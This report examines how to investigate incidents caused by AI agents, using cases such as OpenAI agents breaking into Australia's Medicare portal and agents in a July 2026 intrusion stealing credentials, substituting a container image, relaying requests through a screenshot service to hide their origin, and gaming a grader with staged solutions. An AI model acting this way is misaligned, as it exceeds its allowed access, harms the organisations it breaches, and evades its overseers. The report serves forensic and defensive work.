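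Counts based on a model's judgement are harder to verify. The figure of about 700 attackers, for example, depends on which agents a model classified as taking part. The share of agents interested in tampering with transcripts varied with the definition of interest. A strict search found it in at least 20 percent of agents, while earlier, looser searches found it in about 50 percent.

The two reports also differ on at least one simple count. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them to the board. OpenAI says that an agent shared 14 that day. Both reports quote the same line of the agent's reasoning. The agent may have found two first and the rest later, or one of the reports may be wrong. The messages in which the agent shared the credentials should show which, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

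## Getting the records before they are deleted

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Eighty-three days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, and staff found the email the next day. Many web servers delete their access logs after two weeks, so an investigator who starts that late may find that some of the most useful records have already been deleted.

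### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on November 23. In Australian Eastern Standard Time, the main events were:

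- **June 19, around 4 to 5 a.m.:** The agent broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had written up the incident, which it found while reviewing old training and evaluation runs.
- **September 10, 2:42 a.m.:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public.
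- **September 11, 2:12 p.m.:** Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **September 15:** They confirmed that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to June 18, because it was still June 18 in the US. The email came 83 days after the breach, using either time zone throughout. Counting from June 18 to September 10 gives 84 days, but this mixes the two zones, since OpenAI sent the email on September 9 US time.

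Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed the agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would examine why its systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

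OpenAI's account of the breach changed within three weeks. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's statement published on September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the model retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics.

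The government's early account also looks too reassuring. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said agents' dealings with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access key to query one of those sites, a Victorian health reporting system, though it was unclear how much of the information they queried was meant to be accessible. The sites' logs, if they survive, would be the best check on both accounts.

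### How long discovery took in other cases

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic has since reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach like OpenAI's of Australian government sites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

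Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, which calls this the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's earliest breach was in April, so the Gemini case was at most the first to become known.

OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective later counted more than 15,000 edits by agents.

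| Incident | When agents acted | Who noticed first, and from what | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, from old training and evaluation runs | 54 days until OpenAI's internal note, 83 until it told the agency |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Probably Anthropic, from its transcripts | 91 to 120 days from the earliest breach to public disclosure |
| Gemini's three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear |
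| DseWiki | About two months | Probably the moderators, from the edits | Moderators acted in June; the researchers' findings became public in September |
| A New South Wales government system | Around the end of September | OpenAI, from live monitoring | OpenAI told the state within 48 hours |

Hugging Face, which monitored its own systems, announced the July intrusion a week after the first action it later recovered.

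How a developer classifies an incident can affect whether anyone else hears about it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection, but saw the wiki posts as another example of misaligned behaviour it had already described in its research. A website's owner won't know to save its logs if nobody tells them about the incident.

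### What would have been left

The next table shows when some common records of an action on June 19 would have expired under default settings. The Medicare portal may have kept its logs longer.

| Default period | Example | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | GitHub's record of pushes | June 26 |
| 14 days | Apache and nginx access logs on Ubuntu, a common version of Linux | July 3 |
| 30 days | MySQL's binary log | July 19 |
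| 90 days | The default AWS and Azure logs | September 17 |
| 180 days | Most other events in GitHub's audit log | December 16 |
| 400 days | Google Cloud's log of configuration changes | July 24, 2027 |

OpenAI attributed the gap between finding the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The portal's logs might have helped establish those facts, but they were more likely to expire the longer OpenAI waited. If the portal kept its logs for 90 days, an email on August 12 would have given Services Australia 36 days to copy the entries. The actual email left seven days, and Services Australia took five of them to find it and confirm the weakness. Australia's National Office of Cyber Security heard nine days after the email, by which time the entries would have been deleted.

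But an email on August 12 would still have come too late to save any record deleted by default after 30 days or less. OpenAI would have had to detect the breach sooner to save those.

In Anthropic's case, a log that keeps entries for 90 days would have lost every April entry by July 29, the day before the company's public disclosure. The affected organisations may have heard privately before then.

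OpenAI is reviewing agent activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times. It has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity (The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*) and expects the review to take months. Even a log that keeps entries for 400 days would lose those from November 1, 2025, on December 6, 2026.

Repairs can destroy records that haven't yet expired, as when OpenAI replaced its package server in July and lost the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI says one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the board, so they had no reason to copy it before replacing the server. The same could happen in Australia, where the minister responsible for Services Australia has asked for the Medicare portal's data to be moved to a newer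 platform. Somebody should copy the old server's disk and logs before the agency switches it off.

### Asking for the records

The quickest way to get a counterparty's records is usually to ask for them. OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence" in its first email, and sharing it required no court order.

A company that shares records voluntarily can decide what to leave out. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, says that OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face incident and allowed data on only one week. Wijk and colleagues' report gives a longer period, June 26 to July 13, but confirms that OpenAI chose it.

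METR has asked AI companies for broader access after serious incidents, including complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

A company that buys an agent service can use the contract to require the vendor to keep logs for a year, freeze them on request and hand them over within a few days. This works for vendors but not for most of the websites an agent visits. Services Australia, for example, didn't know an agent was coming, so it could hardly have negotiated a contract about it.

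### Preservation requests and subpoenas

If a record is about to expire, the investigator needs to stop its deletion before arguing about who may see it. US police and other government bodies can send a preservation request under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that covers providers of communication and online storage services. The provider must then keep the records it already has for 90 days, and the government can extend this by another 90. The request doesn't let anyone read the records, and it doesn't cover records created later.

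A private company can't use this procedure. It can write to the holder and ask it to keep the records, but a business with no part in the dispute usually has no duty to keep them until it receives a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. A company that expects to be sued must preserve relevant evidence, and a federal judge can penalise it for losing that evidence.

Courts can also order companies to keep records. In May 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises to users. Its duty to keep new output ended that September.

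A private party normally has to file a lawsuit before it can send a subpoena. If it doesn't know who controlled the agent, it can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to allow early subpoenas, but a short-lived log may expire before the judge agrees. State attorneys general can often demand documents before suing anyone. The Jerusalem Post describes a state investigation, involving Alabama's attorney general, into the Hugging Face incident. The investigation followed a letter to OpenAI from a coalition of states.

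The Stored Communications Act also limits what a subpoena can obtain. A public email provider may not disclose the contents of customers' messages unless an exception applies, such as the sender's or recipient's consent, and a civil subpoena is not an exception. Suppose a company's agent emailed a supplier and then deleted the sent copy. The company can't subpoena the text from the supplier's email provider, but it can subpoena the supplier, who can download the email.

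The provider may give a private party other information, such as when an account connected and from which address. It generally can't volunteer that information to the government outside an emergency or another exception. Police can compel the provider to disclose it, however, and can get message contents with a warrant. The Act doesn't normally cover a shop's own order records or a website's own access log. It is less clear whether the Act covers prompts sent to an AI provider.

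### Records in another country

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider that receives a valid US order must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A foreign government that wants records from a US company traditionally asks the US government to collect them, which can take many months. Australia and the US both belong to the Convention on Cybercrime, which lets a country that is preparing a full request ask another to have the data preserved for at least 60 days.

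Since January 2024, an agreement between Australia and the US has also let Australian authorities send orders directly to US providers in serious criminal cases. The agreement covers data that a provider holds for a user. OpenAI was running the Medicare agent for itself, so the agreement may not cover the agent's transcript.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but allows them to keep what they need for a legal claim. A company that receives a US court subpoena for personal data also needs a legal ground under the GDPR to send the data to the US, such as the transfer being necessary for a legal claim. It should send only the relevant entries.

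### Using the records in a US court

A judge may still exclude a record that the investigator obtained lawfully. US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the business-records rule, makes an exception if:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event;
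- the business kept it in the course of its regular activity; and
- making such records was the business's regular practice.

A witness or a written certificate must establish these points, and the other side can still show that the source or the method was untrustworthy. The rule would typically apply to an employee's note that a customer complained about an agent's refund.

A log entry that no person wrote may not need this exception, because under the federal rules only a person's statement can be hearsay. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker that Google Earth had placed and labelled automatically wasn't hearsay. The party offering such a record must still show that it is authentic, for instance with evidence that the system produces accurate results.

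Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to provide this evidence in a certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. The person would normally verify a copy by comparing hashes, so an investigator should hash each log when copying it. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. A payment processor could use these rules to authenticate its refund log, but the certificate wouldn't prove which of 12 agents had used the processor's key.

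Proposed Rule 707 would apply to machine output that is offered without an expert witness but would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The judge would have to apply the standards for expert testimony, which include sufficient data and reliable methods. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. An ordinary access-log line would probably be unaffected, because it records a fact, not an opinion. A bot-detection score, or a language model's sorting of 17,000 log entries into real attacks and decoys, looks much more like an opinion.

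The federal courts' rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

### What developers and deployers should keep

Proposals for longer retention mostly concern the companies that build and run agents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask them to keep by default:

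- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including reasoning, with times and with identifiers for the session and the anonymised user;
- each attempted tool action, what the tool returned, any errors, and how the agent got access to the tool;
- the state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart; and
- a log of changes to the model and the software around it.

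They also want serious investigations to have access to the same model version under the same conditions. As the Hugging Face investigators found, a company may have shut the model down by then, so the company may need to preserve the model as well as the logs.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep records for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They don't propose a fixed number of days, but they cite Anthropic's practice in 2025 of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. In the Medicare case, a 30-day period would have ended more than three weeks before OpenAI's internal note, so nobody would have known to extend it. OpenAI found the breach because it still had the records of old runs.

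Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. Their examples include agents that make purchases or view weapon-related content. A question about spending on skin medicines wouldn't obviously qualify. Treating unrestricted internet access as a risk in itself would cover more cases like this one.

These recommendations aren't binding, and they don't address the websites, banks and mail providers that agents contact. The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but this requirement had not begun to apply by December 2026. It also won't require a website to keep its access log just because an agent visited. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so an internal training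 run like OpenAI's might also be exempt.

Some counterparties must follow retention rules of their own. For example, the card industry's security standard requires businesses that handle card data to keep audit logs for at least 12 months.

### The cost to privacy and budgets

An agent's full trace can contain passwords, private messages and medical questions. Keeping traces longer leaves more data that thieves could steal or lawyers could demand, so some customers pay for zero data retention. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may prevent a full investigation. They suggest offering them only to carefully selected customers, which might at least reduce misuse.

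Companies can reduce the privacy risk by deleting some details sooner than others. For example, they could delete contents after 30 days but keep times, request numbers, credential identifiers and hashes for a year. An investigator could then see when an agent acted and check whether a file from another source was the one it received, but couldn't recover a lost file from its hash. These smaller records would still need protection, because a network address can identify a person. Someone can also work out a short, predictable text from its hash by hashing every likely value until one matches. Computing the hashes with a secret key prevents this unless the key is disclosed.

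Retention also costs money, but for OpenAI, storing the data costs less than searching it. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) using around 7,000 dedicated AI chips. Storing the same data would cost about $1 million a month at two cents per gigabyte, roughly the list price of ordinary cloud storage. Archive storage would cost even less.

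A small website has a stronger objection, because it would be paying to keep evidence about other companies' agents. It could keep its logs for less time if warnings came quickly. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors training runs live and will notify affected organisations before it fully understands what happened. A warning within 48 hours would leave time to copy every record in the retention table, even GitHub's record of pushes, which is kept for seven days. For the older runs that OpenAI is still reviewing, the warning will often arrive after the logs have been deleted.

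## Actions that leave no outside record, and what a missing record proves

Some of what an agent does never reaches a system that would log it, and keeping logs for longer doesn't help with those actions. When an investigator finds no record of an action, either it didn't happen or it wasn't recorded. To decide which, the investigator needs to estimate how much of the agent's activity the records would have covered.

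### What outside records miss

| Kind of action | Ordinary example | What outside records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside a container that the software later deletes | An agent merges two customer lists in a temporary file and uploads only a summary | The summary |
| Reads that no one logs | An agent looks up a salary in a database that doesn't audit reads | Nothing |
| Content from a cache | An agent installs a software package from its company's mirror, which already has a copy | Nothing at the public package site |
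| Choices not to act | A support agent reads a safety complaint and doesn't pass it on | The complaint's arrival |
| Information the model takes in and uses later | An agent comes across a supplier's lowest acceptable price, then negotiates with that supplier | Perhaps a read, then an ordinary-looking offer |
| Actions through an intermediary | An agent asks a screenshot service to open a web page | A visit from the screenshot service |

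Companies routinely delete containers. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AI training that starts tens or even hundreds of separate sandboxes at every step, runs an agent in each and then deletes them.

Reads can be missing even from a log that is supposed to include them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's documents, and its reads normally appear in the company's audit log. In July 2025, an employee of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that some were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it kept the read out of the log. heise online's *AI assistant* instead describes an empty log entry, which would still show that someone had used Copilot at that time.

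An agent that decides not to pass on a complaint leaves the same outside records as one that crashed before reading it. Only the agent's trace, or the model provider's copy of the conversation, is likely to show which happened.

According to Wijk and colleagues, agents in the July 2026 intrusion worked out how their test generated its secret strings, so they could produce the right answer without doing the task. They expected the grader to disqualify any agent that had seen the string too early, and called such agents "poisoned". Some then looked for ways to stage a solution that looked legitimate. If one had succeeded, a record of its submitted answer would have looked the same as an honest agent's.

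The same agents also used intermediaries. In one evaluation run described by OpenAI, an agent put a small web page, including a script, inside a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The service's browser ran the script, which fetched data from other sites and wrote it onto the page. The agent then read the data from the screenshot. In one case, the data came from Hugging Face. Its access log would presumably have contained the screenshot service's network address and a stolen token, but nothing pointing to OpenAI.

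### When silence is evidence

Finding no record of an action is good evidence that it didn't happen only if the action would probably have left one. That is, P(no record found | action happened) must be low. If the search finds every relevant record, this probability is 1 minus the coverage, which is the share of such actions that leave a record. An investigator who doesn't know the coverage therefore can't tell how strong the evidence is.

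Bayes' rule gives the updated probability. Let p be the probability of the action before the search and c the coverage. If the records never contain actions that didn't happen:

P(action happened | no record) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is an even chance that an agent copied a customer file. If the logs cover 95 percent of such copies, finding no record of one cuts the probability to 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5 percent. If they cover 30 percent, it falls only to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41 percent. An investigator could accurately write "We found no evidence of copying" in both cases.

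The starting probability also matters. If the agent's trace contains a plan to copy the file, the investigator might start at 90 percent. If logs with 95 percent coverage then show no copy, there is still a 31 percent chance that the agent copied the file.

A careless search has the same effect as poor coverage. If the logs contain 95 percent of copies but the search finds only 80 percent of the entries, the effective coverage is 76 percent. If the chance that a copy was made was 50 percent before the search, finding no entry lowers it to about 19 percent.

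A missing record is stronger evidence against an action the agent would have repeated many times than against one it would have taken once. If a log captures 30 percent of actions and misses each one independently, the chance that it misses all ten repetitions of an action is about 3 percent. If someone had switched off logging for the whole system, none of the ten would be recorded, so the repetition would add no evidence.

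### Measuring coverage

The direct way to measure coverage is to perform an action and look for its record. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how the monitoring company Datadog did this with Microsoft's tool for building agents. Its researchers created a test agent, changed its login and logging settings, published it and shared it. They waited 24 hours, then searched the audit log. They found no record of four types of change that Microsoft had documented as logged.

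One of the unrecorded changes was turning off an agent's conversation logging. Someone could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and questioned it anonymously, leaving the company with no record of the changes or the conversations.

Coverage can also change from month to month. Datadog found the gap in August 2025. When it checked Microsoft's repair in October, all four types appeared in the log. In November, two were missing again, and they were still appearing inconsistently in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. A test in October would therefore not have shown which types were missing from the log for an incident in November.

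A few successful tests don't establish high coverage. If an investigator performs an action 20 times and finds all 20 records, the true coverage could still be as low as about 86 percent. Showing that coverage is at least 95 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of error, takes about 59 successes in a row.

Tests of ordinary use can also overstate how well a log captures actions that someone is trying to hide. Most Copilot users had no reason to ask for a summary without a link, so a test with normal requests might have found nearly every read in the log. But an employee who knew that leaving out the link kept the read out of the log could have avoided it every time. Pistachio reports that Microsoft planned to finish its fix on August 17, 2025, and had no plans to tell customers about the problem. Companies that rely on logs from before then may not know about the gap.

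### OpenAI's substituted image

OpenAI's report on the July 2026 intrusion contains a negative finding that readers can examine this way. From July 9, an agent exploited a flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, to save an agent-controlled container image (the package of files from which a container starts) under a trusted image's name. If OpenAI's test system had then used that name to start a container, it could have run the agents' image and given an agent control of the target that the agent was meant to hack.

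OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image". Several records could have shown a download or a run:

- Artifactory's request log, which would normally list each download of the image with its time and the address of the machine that asked for it.
- Logs on the machine that started the container. To be useful, these would have to include the image's hash, because the trusted and substituted images had the same name.
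- Network logs, if the substituted image contacted the agents when it started.

Logs from the outside company that hosted the agents' image wouldn't have helped much, because Artifactory could fetch the image once and then serve its own copy.

OpenAI doesn't mention any of these records when it reports the finding, or say what they cover. It evidently had part of Artifactory's request log, because its timeline includes the status codes of requests from July 6 and July 8. The finding is strong if OpenAI searched a complete download log and found no downloads of this image.

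The records may also have gaps. The agents' administrator access to Artifactory might have let them alter its logs, though there is no sign that they did. Starting on July 20, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the affected cluster and its storage. OpenAI doesn't say whether it copied the compromised machines before wiping them, though it says it preserved the storage of an earlier Artifactory installation that it took offline on July 5.

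The starting probability is just as uncertain. OpenAI doesn't say how long the substituted image stayed in the cache or how many containers would have used it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, so new targets were probably starting then, though perhaps none from this image. An agent whose image had run would have had reason to tell the others, so the absence of such a message on the message board is some evidence that the image didn't run. All of this makes OpenAI's conclusion plausible, but readers can't tell whether its search was closer to the 95 percent case or the 30 percent one.

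OpenAI similarly says its investigation hasn't found evidence of any effect on Organization 1, the company whose storage the agents used, beyond the use of one customer's account. Organization 1's own logs would be the best place to check this, and OpenAI doesn't mention having seen them.

Hugging Face also reported finding no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. It said it had verified that its software images and packages were clean. Such verification is usually a stronger finding than a lack of evidence, because an investigator can compare every current image with a trusted copy but can find a past download only if something recorded it. The comparison would still miss an image that somebody changed and later restored.

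A negative finding may also cover less than a reader assumes. Dubach points out that Hugging Face finding no bulk database extraction from the machines it examined doesn't mean that no data left. OpenAI's report describes the agents' script uploading limited results from a database used by the dataset servers. Both accounts can be true, because Hugging Face's finding covers only bulk extraction.

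### Estimating what both records missed

The overlap between two lists of an agent's actions can help an investigator estimate how many actions are on neither list. Suppose the agent's trace contains 480 actions, outside logs contain 520, and 450 are in both. The investigator has seen 550 different actions (480 + 520 − 450).

The outside logs caught 450 of the 480 actions in the trace, or 93.75 percent. If they caught the same share of all the agent's actions, the total is:

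480 × 520 / 450 ≈ 555

About five actions are therefore missing from both lists.

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check what share of a later catch is marked. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* dates the underlying calculation to at least 1787. Epidemiologists now use it to estimate how complete disease registers are.

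*Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* sets out the usual assumptions of the method. Applied to an agent, they require that both lists cover the same period and kinds of action, that every action has the same chance of being on a given list, and that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. The investigator must also match the lists correctly. If 20 true matches were missed, the overlap would be 430 and the estimated total would rise to about 580, even though the agent had taken no more actions.

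The most serious problem is that both lists may miss the same kinds of action. Suppose the agent also made 200 file changes through a background script in a container that the software later deleted. Neither the trace nor any outside log contains them. The true total is about 755, but the estimate is still 555 because the three numbers in the calculation are unchanged.

The estimate can also be far too low when both lists include a few of the hidden actions. In the next example, each list contains 90 percent of an agent's direct API calls and 10 percent of the actions its background scripts took.

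| | True number | In the trace | In outside logs | In both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API calls | 500 | 450 | 450 | 405 | 500 |
| Background scripts | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 500 |
| Combined | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 410 | 610 |

Within each row, the lists are independent and the estimate is right. Combining the rows gives an estimate of 610 instead of 1,000, because an action that appears on one list is probably an API call, which is likely to be on the other list too. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same effect among people whose chances of being on a list differ.

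Splitting the actions by kind fixes the problem in this example, but the estimate for background scripts depends on only five actions that appear in both lists. If chance had made that number three or eight, the estimate would have been about 830 or 310. Splitting doesn't help with kinds of action that neither list can contain.

*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that an investigator with only two lists can't test whether they are independent. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. The review suggests that French hospital records and disease registers may overlap too much, because the doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report it to the register. Agent records can have a similar weakness. If a standard payment tool both writes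 to the trace and attaches the reference number that investigators search for in the processor's log, a refund made without that tool could be missing from both the trace and the search results.

The estimate can also be too high. If an investigator requests outside logs mainly for periods when the trace is missing, the overlap between the logs and the trace will be artificially small.

The July 2026 intrusion left at least three sources that could serve as lists: OpenAI's transcripts, the agents' logs on the machine at Modal, and Hugging Face's own logs. Neither company appears to have published how many actions each source recorded and how many appeared in more than one, so outsiders can't use this method to estimate the number that none of them recorded.

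### What gateways, receipts and snapshots would add

Better records could fill some of these gaps in future incidents. Engineers have proposed forcing an agent's traffic through a gateway that logs it, having services sign receipts for what they receive, and saving copies of the agent's container.

| Kind of action | Logging gateway | Receipts from services | Container snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
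| Work inside a deleted container | No | No | Yes, except changes made and undone between snapshots |
| Reads that no one logs | Yes, if the traffic crosses the gateway | Yes, if the service issues receipts for reads | Sometimes, if a copy remains in a file or in memory |
| Content from a cache | Yes, if the cache is beyond the gateway | No, because the request doesn't reach the service | Sometimes |
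| Choices not to act | Can show that no request left | Can suggest that no request arrived | No |
| Information used later | Can show that it arrived | Can show that the agent requested it | Can show that the agent had it |
| Actions through an intermediary | The request to the intermediary | Perhaps, but the receipt may go to someone else | Perhaps the prepared request |

**Gateways.** OpenAI already had a partial gateway, WebCache, that let some research agents reach the internet. On May 26, 2026, agents used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline shows, to the minute, when they deployed the relay, first sent a Google search through it, and used it to deploy a second one. OpenAI apparently took these details from WebCache's records, so the gateway preserved evidence of actions that the target sites would have attributed to the relay.

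A gateway that records full web addresses could also have helped reveal the screenshot trick, because the address contained the script. A gateway that records only site names would have shown just a visit to a screenshot service.

Gateways are software that agents can attack, as they did with Artifactory. OpenAI is now adding separate layers of network controls, sensors on the machines, and protections to stop agents from changing their own network limits. It hasn't published the drawbacks of these measures, but researchers will have less freedom, since high-risk agents may use only a cached internet service. A gateway that decrypts traffic to log its contents also collects passwords and private data in one place.

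Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. After handling the request, the service records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the record for the owner, signs it, and publishes it in a public append-only log. The agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key.

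Receipts need little computing time or storage. In tests on a laptop, each receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 467 bytes to store. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated public log, so these times don't include sending receipts over a network.

Adoption is a much bigger obstacle. Figuera writes that no service used the system in 2026 and that services have little reason to start. Several existing products instead sign records at a gateway or proxy. This doesn't require outside services to cooperate, but the company running the agent then controls the signing key.

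Even with full adoption, an empty log wouldn't show whether an agent did nothing or acted where nobody issues receipts. Valid receipts wouldn't show that the set is complete either. If the public log held 20 receipts and returned only 10, all 10 would pass every check. To guard against such omissions, the owner could download the whole log, or services could publish each receipt in several logs.

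The service encrypts each receipt for the owner named in the token, so when an agent uses a leaked token, the receipt goes to the token's owner and not to the company running the agent. The receipt might alert the owner, but it wouldn't tell them whose agent used the token.

The software that runs the agent can also issue receipts. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), it creates exactly one for every tool call. These receipts can expose an agent that claims a call it never made or leaves one out of its answer. They can also be good evidence that an agent chose not to act. If a complete list of tool calls contains no call to the escalation tool, the agent didn't use that tool to pass on the complaint. But whoever controls the software controls the receipts, and a receipt for starting a script doesn't list what the script did.

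Receipts also create privacy risks. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that they can retain sensitive content or identifiers that link records, and calls for access controls and limits on retention.

Taking a snapshot of a container's files and memory is the only one of these remedies that preserves work the agent did entirely inside the container. Saving only the files is simpler but loses whatever a running program held in memory, such as a decryption key.

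Researchers have developed fast snapshots mostly so that agents can undo a step and try another. Dong and colleagues measured 1,072 milliseconds per snapshot for one existing sandbox and 840 for another, compared with about 11 for DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed. At one snapshot per tool call, a run with 300 calls would need about five minutes of snapshots in the first sandbox, four minutes in the second and three seconds in DeltaBox. DeltaBox also takes snapshots while the agent is waiting for the model, so they cause no noticeable delay.

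Storage could be a bigger problem than time. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, an average of 12.2 percent of a sandbox's memory changed at each step. For a sandbox with 1 GB of memory, saving those changes for 300 steps would take about 37 GB before compression. The saved files would also contain any passwords that were in memory.

Systems built to undo steps also need changes before investigators can rely on them. DeltaBox skips snapshots after actions that only read data, and it deletes snapshots that the agent can no longer return to. *Planarian* (2026), a similar system, changes an earlier checkpoint's recorded creation time after restoring it, so that the checkpoint software will accept it. An investigator who trusted that timestamp would date the checkpoint too late.

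No gateway, receipt or snapshot can show that a piece of information changed a later decision. The best test may be to rerun the decision with and without the information. For example, an investigator could restore an agent to its state before it saw a supplier's lowest price, then run the negotiation many times with the price and many times without it. If the offers were much the same, the price probably made little difference. The experiment requires a suitable snapshot and access to the same version of the model.
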